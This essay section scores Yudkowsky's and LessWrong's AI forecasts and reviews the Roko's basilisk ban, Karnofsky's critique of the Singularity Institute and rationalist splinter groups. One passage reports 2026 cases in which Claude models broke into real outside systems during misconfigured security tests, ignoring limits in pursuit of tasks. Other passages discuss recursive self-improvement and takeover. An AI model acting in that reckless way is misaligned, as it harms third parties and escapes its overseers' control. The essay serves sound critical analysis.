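Some readers had predicted parts of this. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* objected that he seemed to think an AI's mind would be written in its code. The commenter expected a fairly small program that would learn a vast number of coefficients and connections, perhaps in a neural network. Another, on *What I Think, If Not Why*, also from 2008, liked the argument that AGI would take massive resources. A third, on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, thought a secretive organisation could stay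 ahead only if it was big and well funded. These comments are easy to pick out now, but with so many people guessing, some were bound to be right, and readers at the time had no way of knowing which.

### Which claims have held up

| Claim | Who made it | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology threatens humanity by 2010 | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
| The Institute builds a superhuman AI, probably by 2010 | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
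| A small team with little computing power builds the first powerful AI | Yudkowsky | Almost certainly wrong |
| Somebody will build agents even if tools are safer | Muehlhauser | Borne out |
| AI can remain a tool that advises people | Karnofsky | True at first, then overtaken |
| Computing power and accumulated knowledge matter most | Hanson | Largely borne out |
| AI will be a collection of many specialised parts | Hanson | Mostly wrong |
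| AI agents will override limits that get in their way | Omohundro, the Institute | Partly borne out |
| AI improves itself explosively | Good, Yudkowsky | Undecided |
| The first project to succeed gains control of the future | Yudkowsky | Undecided |
| AI makes the economy double in weeks or months | Hanson | Undecided |

The first popular chatbots fitted Karnofsky's picture of AI as a tool fairly well, since they answered questions and left people to decide what to do. Companies then gave the same kind of model access to computers and the internet, because customers will pay more for finished work than for instructions on how to do it. This required no new kind of machine, so tools were easier to turn into agents than Karnofsky had hoped in 2012.

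He was closer to the truth when he suspected that training an AI to help people would also teach it something about what they want. The Institute's stories about AI often involved a machine that followed its instructions so literally that it caused a disaster. A chatbot in 2026 can easily explain why killing everyone is a bad way to end suffering. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the hard part was always getting a machine to act on human values, which takes more than understanding them.

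Recent incidents lend that reply some support. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, but found no attempt at concealment.

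The models resembled Omohundro's chess robot in that they ignored limits that stood in the way of an assigned task. This doesn't show that they wanted power or were trying to survive, and the misleading instructions partly explain their behavior. The incidents therefore support the general warning that capable agents may do harmful things their builders never asked for, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

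Hanson's predictions about the nature of AI were better than Yudkowsky's in some ways and worse in others. He argued that useful minds consist mostly of accumulated knowledge, and neural networks absorb a great deal of it from human writing. He also expected advances to spread, and several companies now have systems of roughly similar ability. But he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end. He also expected an AI to need many separate modules. Instead, one general design has taken over field after field, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the basic architecture of a mind could be simple.

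Yudkowsky and Hanson had also argued about whether an AI project could stay secret. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson suggested that if a takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Another commenter thought people might not want to destroy a visible AI, since it would probably be doing something useful, such as running the best search engine. This last forecast was the best of the three, as companies have developed AI in public view and more than a billion people use it.

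### Self-improvement remains undecided

The biggest open question is whether AI will improve itself explosively. Karnofsky told the donor Jaan Tallinn, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), that the relevance of the Institute's work depended heavily on the answer. An economist writing on Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that he took the idea seriously at all. The economist wrote that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

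In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer reports that several new companies are now pursuing AI that designs better AI, and that the leading developers are thinking about it too. He asked an ordinary commercial model to train a new language model from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested various ideas, some of which worked. The new model was still far weaker than the one that built it, which Conitzer thought unsurprising because his account gave him little computing power and scale matters so much.

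He also argued that the term needs a clearer definition. If self-improvement includes a process that AI greatly speeds up but people still partly carry out, it seems to be happening already. Yudkowsky meant an AI that takes over the whole process and soon far surpasses everyone else. Nobody has seen this happen. In terms of the earlier calculation, AI now contributes to each round of improvement, but nobody knows whether the gains are large enough to keep growing without people.

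People close to the subject disagree about what would happen if AI began improving itself. "When AI Builds Itself", an Anthropic post quoted by Conitzer, says self-improvement alone is unlikely to transform industry or society immediately. For example, a drug trial that takes decades would still take decades. This seems closer to an economist's view of progress than to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI rapidly improving itself in a basement, although the post also calls for ways to slow or pause development.

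In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on when it would be acceptable to let AI improve itself. The members' proposals ranged from fixing computer security to making sure that an AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. He thought the proposals differed so much because some members were imagining a better version of today's software, while others were imagining an intelligence whose actions people could no longer understand.

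He also noted that leading AI models had failed over the previous two years in new ways that he wasn't sure anyone had clearly anticipated. This counts against both sides of the old debate. The Institute warned of danger before most people did, but it described a machine quite unlike the ones now causing problems.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

LessWrong members had asked about Yudkowsky's record years earlier. In *Discussion Yudkowsky's Actual Accomplishments*, one member wondered whether he had successfully predicted anything and wanted to see his beliefs "pay rent", which in the Sequences means telling people what to expect.

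In June 2022, Garfinkel argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had studied AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay suggesting that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could at best "die with dignity". The essay contained few new arguments but frightened many readers, and Garfinkel thought this showed how much they relied on Yudkowsky's authority.

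Garfinkel cited the failed forecasts about nanotechnology and the Institute's own AI, and then the basement scenario. Hanson once asked Yudkowsky about a 10^20-fold increase in economic output within a week. Yudkowsky thought that was too fast except at the very end, once an AI had nanotechnology, but he still expected enormous jumps. Garfinkel considered this an extreme prediction with weak support, since we can infer little about how much computing power an AI needs from the short length of the human genome or the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

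Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. Yudkowsky recalled giving AI catastrophe a probability of around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify it. He also criticised Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with consistent choices must act as if maximising a single measure of value. Critics say these arguments are little help in predicting how a real AI will behave. After discussing the post with readers, Garfinkel wrote that he might drop the coherence example, and that he had done too little to defend his main conclusion about deference.

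He acknowledged that he had picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, and that a complete list would look better. He still thought the examples showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which he still considered extremely high.

One reply was that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the worst predictions and had since disowned his work from before about 2003. Someone compared the nanotechnology essay to a silly piece of schoolwork. Garfinkel answered that few students conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to prevent it. He also said that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mostly discussed his failure to see that AI itself was dangerous, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to have learned to be less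 confident in his forecasts. This is not quite fair, because Yudkowsky used his own forecast of AI by 2025 as an example of bad reasoning in his 2008 chapter on bias.

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who had criticised strong Bayesianism, made a better reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought this mattered less than his originality. He argued that people who have made fewer mistakes have often made no large claims, and that anyone who explores a new subject will make mistakes. Yudkowsky had taken AI risk seriously when hardly anyone did, and effective altruists had moved strongly towards his views over the following decade. Ngo thought this was much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

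Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but argued that the first person to propose an idea isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. He gave the example of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, since nobody would decide whether it is correct by asking its inventor. Pioneers may become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they become confident quickly.

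The argument then turned to how much confidence matters in practice. Ngo imagined a project that is worthwhile only if Yudkowsky's main ideas are correct. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and other researchers are 10% sure. Someone who thinks he is twice as confident as he should be can lower his figure to 45%, and then give it 30% of the weight:

$$0.3\times 0.45+0.7\times 0.1\approx 0.2$$

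The result is only twice the 10% that the other researchers would give. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision, because everything else about such projects is so uncertain.

Another commenter replied that the difference can be far larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic that would end humanity helps in only one future out of 10,000, but it helps in more than half of them if that chance is below 50%. Ngo was right that an overconfident thinker can still notice important things. But people who have to divide money between AI and other dangers also need to know the probability, and Garfinkel's warning is useful for that.

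### What a few predictions can prove

Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking AI seriously in 2000. But his prediction that AI would be powerful and dangerous is hard to score, because it fits outcomes as different as an AI built in a basement and a chatbot that helps criminals. His precise claims about dates and methods are easier to check, and most of them have failed. Supporters and critics tend to judge his record differently because supporters count the general warning and critics count the details.

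The numbers are also too small. Suppose a reliable thinker gets 70% of big predictions right and an unreliable one gets 40%. If someone has made n predictions and k were right, the evidence in favor of reliability is

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.6}\right)^{n-k}$$

With three right out of six, this is about 0.67, or odds of 1.5 to 1 against the thinker being reliable. With four right, the odds are about 2.3 to 1 in favor. A single disputed prediction can therefore reverse the verdict, and the table above contains several. If 60 out of 100 had come true, the odds would be about 350 to 1 in favor, and one doubtful case would hardly matter.

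Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the predictions as independent. Yudkowsky's expectations about the basement, the small team and the modest computer all came from one idea, that intelligence depends on a few deep insights. If that idea was wrong, they were likely to fail together, so counting them as three failures exaggerates the evidence against him. Counting his successes separately has the same problem.

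Yudkowsky's record is also poor evidence about the reasoning LessWrong taught. He made his worst forecasts at least five years before he began the Sequences, so they can't show how well the advice in the Sequences works. He made the basement prediction later, but Hanson knew the same probability theory and research on bias and predicted something different.

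## How the community checked its own ideas

LessWrong's members were supposed to reason better together than any one of them could alone, including Yudkowsky, because other readers could find the mistakes in an essay before many people believed it. Members commented and voted, had customs for arguing fairly, and sometimes bet money.

### Comments, votes and bets

Open comments worked best when a reader knew something the author didn't. Under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, for instance, a reader wrote that a friend who studied accounting, on hearing about the Institute, had asked whether an outside accountant audited its books. Asking this required no understanding of AI. The two of them searched and found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never donate to an organisation without one.

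Votes carried less information than comments. Until 2022 members had only one kind of vote, so a high score could mean that readers agreed with a comment or just that they thought it was well argued. In 2012 the site began deducting five points of karma from members who replied to a heavily downvoted comment. This discouraged people from replying to trolls, but it also penalized them for arguing with an unpopular critic. In 2014 the moderators banned a user for downvoting other members' comments in bulk.

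Still, readers rewarded criticism of the community's leaders. Karnofsky's 2012 post against the Singularity Institute became one of the highest-rated posts in the forum's history.

A crowd is much more reliable than one person only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two readers have a correlation of ρ. Then n readers are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

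If ρ is 0.1, a hundred readers count for about as much as nine independent ones, and no number of readers can count for more than ten. Nobody has measured ρ on LessWrong, but it was probably well above zero on subjects the Sequences covered, since many members had learned the same terms and examples from the same author. Yudkowsky therefore had less reason to be reassured when his readers didn't correct his physics, because those who had learned the subject from him were badly placed to notice a mistake.

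Members had a custom of "steelmanning" opponents, which meant answering the strongest version of their case, even if they put it badly. The weakness is that the person replying decides which version is strongest. In Alexander's dispute with Stephanie Zvan, for example, a commenter, rather than Alexander, suggested the stronger reading of her complaint. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard, the ideological Turing test, in which opponents are the judges. People must state an opposing view so well that its supporters mistake them for believers.

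Bets make people say exactly what they expect and pay if they are wrong. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky was paid first because he couldn't collect after the end of the world. Ignoring interest, the terms favor him only if the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is above 50%, but he said the bet didn't necessarily express a firm opinion. Bets also don't work for questions that no future event will settle, such as whether many-worlds is true.

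### The decision theory behind Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 Yudkowsky shut down all discussion of an argument that relied on a theory of rational choice he had developed. The forum's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* explains the theory using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

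Players who follow causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, treat each other's choices as already fixed. Defecting then pays $15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing, so both players defect and get $1. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice and each get either $10 or $1, so you should cooperate. Players who follow Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory cooperate in this case, and also with other players if everyone uses the theory and knows that the others do. The theory takes account of the link between the players' choices, even though neither choice causes the other.

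Roko noticed that such a link might also connect people living at different times. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob, who has not been born yet, will make decisions. If she knows that Bob will punish her unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to leave it now. Roko put a future Friendly AI in Bob's place. A benevolent AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might punish people who had known about the danger to humanity and had not given all their spare income to reducing it. He thought it would especially target people who had considered this argument, because they would be best able to predict its behavior. Reading the post was therefore supposed to put people in danger, so the idea was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

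Roko meant this as a reason not to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky wanted, though many later accounts describe it as an argument for giving money to the Institute. When one commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

Commenters generally rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for their past choices uses resources and can't change what they did. That objection isn't quite enough, since timeless decision theory sometimes recommends keeping a promise after the benefit has arrived. But a threat like this is useful only against people who would give in to it. If Alice ignores all such threats, Bob gains nothing by being an agent who carries them out.

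Yudkowsky later illustrated the general principle with two people dividing $10. One demands $6 and threatens to leave both of them with nothing. The other should agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the person making the demand expects slightly less than

$$\$6\times\tfrac{5}{6}=\$5$$

which is no better than asking for a fair half. He also argued that blackmail across time would require people to know far more about the future AI than anyone does, and that the AI would prefer to have people believe the threat without going to the trouble of carrying it out. These are good reasons to reject Roko's argument, although the wiki's authors acknowledge that nobody has formally proved that such decision theories resist blackmail.

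### Deletion and the five-year ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in an angry comment, partly in capitals, calling him an idiot and telling him not to think in detail about distant blackmailers. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject, and the ban lasted about five years. He said he wanted to avoid giving future AIs a motive for blackmail and to spare people nightmares. Roko had reported that someone at the Institute was having them.

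In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He had feared that some variant might work, and he considered the probability that it was true "irrelevant" because reading about it could not benefit anyone. This fits his original comment, in which he doubted that anybody knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote there that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so outsiders had some reason to think he was afraid of the idea.

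His reasoning also left out the main benefit of open discussion: readers had seen what was wrong with the argument. Deleting the thread removed their objections along with the post. For years, anyone who heard about the basilisk elsewhere and came to LessWrong for an answer found that discussion of it was banned. He had objected when donors let a remote possibility of enormous harm outweigh everything else, but he made a similar mistake here by not weighing the possible harm against the benefit of discussion.

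The ban made the idea famous. RationalWiki, a site critical of the community, became the main source on the affair and said that members really believed in the danger. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". When the webcomic xkcd mentioned it later that year, a member wrote in *Today's xkcd* that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the idea, but Yudkowsky could hardly complain after censoring discussion of it for years.

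### How many members believed it

There are no figures from 2010, but the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* included a section on the basilisk. About half of the survey's 3,083 respondents answered these questions.

| | Respondents | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's argument is correct | 75 | 5.1% |
| It is correct, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
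| It is not correct | 1,055 | 71.8% |
| Have ever felt anxious about it | 331 | 20.6% |
| Longest period of worry was a day or more | 93 | 6.1% |
| Worried about it at the time of the survey | 89 | 5.5% |

*The figures for past anxiety and current worry include people who said they worry about everything.*

The share of real believers may be below 5%, since eight people who called the basilisk argument correct also said they didn't know what it was. Respondents who called it correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but together they had given only about $6,600, or 5% of the total. This gives little support to critics who suspected MIRI of profiting from the basilisk.

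A few people had a much worse time, and 13 said they had worried for a month or longer. The survey came six years after the post, and only 13% of its respondents were still regular readers of LessWrong, so it can't show how the original readers reacted. But its results make it very unlikely that belief in the basilisk was ever normal in the community.

The episode also shows how one of the community's virtues could hurt people. A member wrote in *Where can I read about the Roko's basilisk drama* (2022) that the community valued taking weird ideas seriously, and that this idea became more horrifying the more seriously people took it. Someone who distrusted long arguments about hypothetical minds would probably have found it less distressing.

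### Karnofsky's case against the organisation

The Singularity Institute's mistakes were harder to ignore than a forum's because it was spending donors' money. In June 2010, Karnofsky told GiveWell's readers that he didn't consider the Institute a strong opportunity to do good. In the second half of his 2012 post, he set aside his objections about AI and asked whether the Institute was competent.

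Karnofsky thought that an organisation making such enormous claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued them well. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had heard both speak at the Institute's conferences and got the impression that they disagreed with its views. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil thought safety depended on openness and strong institutions.

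He also thought the Institute avoided tests of its own ability. A charity has to seek out the kind of feedback that a business gets from its customers. He suggested that the Institute develop something harmless, and preferably saleable, that outsiders would recognise as an achievement. Its actual goals were either trivial, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

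This mattered more because the staff and their supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and agreed with nearly everything in them. But he compared them to good essays on what makes a great basketball player, which wouldn't prove that their author could play. Yudkowsky himself had warned against calling anyone a rationalist except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", and Karnofsky saw no achievements of that kind. He worried that people who overrated their own rationality would explain away disagreement as a failing in their critics, hire people who already agreed with them and trust their untested theories too much.

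Karnofsky found a more ordinary failure in the Institute's accounts. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803, or 22% of that year's $541,080 budget, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation from the Institute. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for later use. But he also praised the Institute's new managers and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

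### What the Institute admitted and changed

Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. In a comment under the post, he listed the improvements made since he and a new development director arrived in September 2011. The Institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and records of what its main projects cost. Three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. In July 2012 he added that two former employees had taken the stolen money, and that the Institute had won judgments requiring them to repay all of it. It had recovered only several thousand dollars by then.

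Most of these reforms began before Karnofsky published his post, so it did not cause them. Yudkowsky commented that they had required more funding than was available in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, pointing out that many had cost almost nothing and came straight from a beginner's handbook on running nonprofits. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He wrote that the Institute had "tested every method except the method of trying" and called the cause "a gap in general rationality".

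Yudkowsky said he had known he couldn't run the organisation and had hoped others would. A commenter with experience of other charities thought the pattern was normal, since many charities take years to make changes that look obvious afterwards. Another person who knew the Institute recalled that its visiting fellows earned points for LessWrong karma and conference papers, but none for finding and fixing problems in the organisation.

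Muehlhauser resisted Karnofsky's demand for visible success, arguing that rationality predicts success only weakly because money, intelligence and willpower matter too. He conceded, though, that he and his staff had often overestimated how rational they were. Karnofsky answered that rationality strongly predicts success among people with a decent education and no urgent material needs. Neither settled the general question, but Muehlhauser's own account supports Karnofsky's point about the Institute, because its staff had failed at inexpensive tasks that needed neither luck nor genius.

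A commenter suggested a reason why people who knew so much about bias could make such mistakes. Psychologists study errors that are easy to demonstrate, such as letting a wheel of fortune influence a guess about African countries, but hardly anyone's life goes wrong because of these errors. The commenter thought LessWrong's members were good at avoiding them but much worse at avoiding practical errors, which did more harm.

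The Institute later narrowed its work, handing its annual conference to another organisation and leaving the teaching of rationality to CFAR. It also began holding research workshops. Karnofsky kept questioning its leaders, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) he pressed them on who was doing what. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. It gave $3.75 million the next year, partly because an outside expert had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably, the kind of outside test Karnofsky had asked for in 2012.

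### Was it a cult?

Critics have long called the community a cult. Spencer Greenberg guessed on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, that people associate perhaps five to ten traits with cults, and call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. LessWrong had at least two, since its members held strong beliefs that most people don't share and many looked up to its founder. In 2025, Anna Salamon of CFAR told *The New York Times* that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or extinction is already part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

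The anthropologist Beth Singler made a more careful comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), using the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that work like religious ones among people who don't consider themselves religious. She traced how the argument drew on older religious ones. She also noted that the community treated the Singularity as a being with intentions, although its members were openly atheist and considered religion the opposite of rationality. Her comparison helps explain why a threat of future punishment disturbed some readers so much. It can't show whether AI is dangerous, because an argument that resembles a religious one can still be correct.

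Yudkowsky had argued in 2007 that every group with a cause tends to become cultish unless its members work against it, so people should look at what a group does and not waste time on whether to call it a cult. By that standard LessWrong did fairly well. Many members disagreed with him about many-worlds and cryonics, and they heavily upvoted Karnofsky's criticism. The Institute put a recent intern, Muehlhauser, in charge and let him describe its failures in public. One commenter could think of only one established organisation that would have done that.

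People can be free to disagree and still get most of their ideas from one another. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the larger movement that later formed around effective altruism and the risks of AI. They argued that its members build their community and produce their knowledge through practices that reinforce each other, such as web forums, career advice and forecasting. A newcomer may learn the arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them and then do research that other forum members judge, so the judges can end up with similar views even if nobody forbids dissent.

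### Groups that went wrong

The charge came up again in 2025, after the press linked six violent deaths to the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists who had come out of the rationalist community. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with the Zizians and other groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, which gave unusual access but made it harder to be impartial. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and considered the community remarkably functional overall.

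Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs themselves caused the harm, whereas academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as excuses for a leader's control. The Zizians had argued for years that correct decision theory requires people to escalate whenever someone threatens them. LessWrong's members had rejected the basilisk partly because people can ignore blackmail, but the Zizians used a similar idea to justify fighting. They also cut themselves off from friends who might have talked them out of it.

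Staff at Leverage Research, an independent organisation, developed their own theory of psychology and spent hours using it on one another. Some used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and over time many came to believe occult powers were real. Teams kept their work secret from one another, so the more sensible ones couldn't correct the rest.

Brennan blamed the combination of acting on the full implications of an idea and being willing to break with convention, both of which rationalists admire. Someone who does both needs to be right, because nobody has tried out the results. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, added that some members who rejected ordinary experts deferred to less typical authorities instead of thinking for themselves.

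The healthier groups had work that could visibly fail. Members of one early shared house learned to program and found jobs, and the Leverage team that developed a cryptocurrency did better than the teams whose members analysed one another's minds. CFAR mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped any technique that didn't seem to help. Brennan's advice about outside tests was much the same as the advice Karnofsky gave the Institute in 2012.

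None of this shows that rationalists go wrong more often than other people. Brennan had no comparison group, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are just more interesting when they go wrong. The British writer Ian Leslie noted that most rationalists were appalled by the Zizians, though he agreed with Brennan that the case was not entirely isolated. Han observed that even admitting to reading rationalist blogs can be awkward in progressive circles, partly because some rationalists take disreputable thinkers seriously. Such guilt by association isn't evidence about the quality of anyone's reasoning. The Zizians' decision theory is relevant, because a habit the community encouraged helped turn a bad argument into violence.

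Brennan advised readers to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable. Brennan also advised them to discuss what "everyone" believes with somebody outside the group whom no member introduced to them. Under the formula for shared errors, a hundred members whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 9.2 independent judges. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises that to 10.2, a higher figure than any number of new members could reach.
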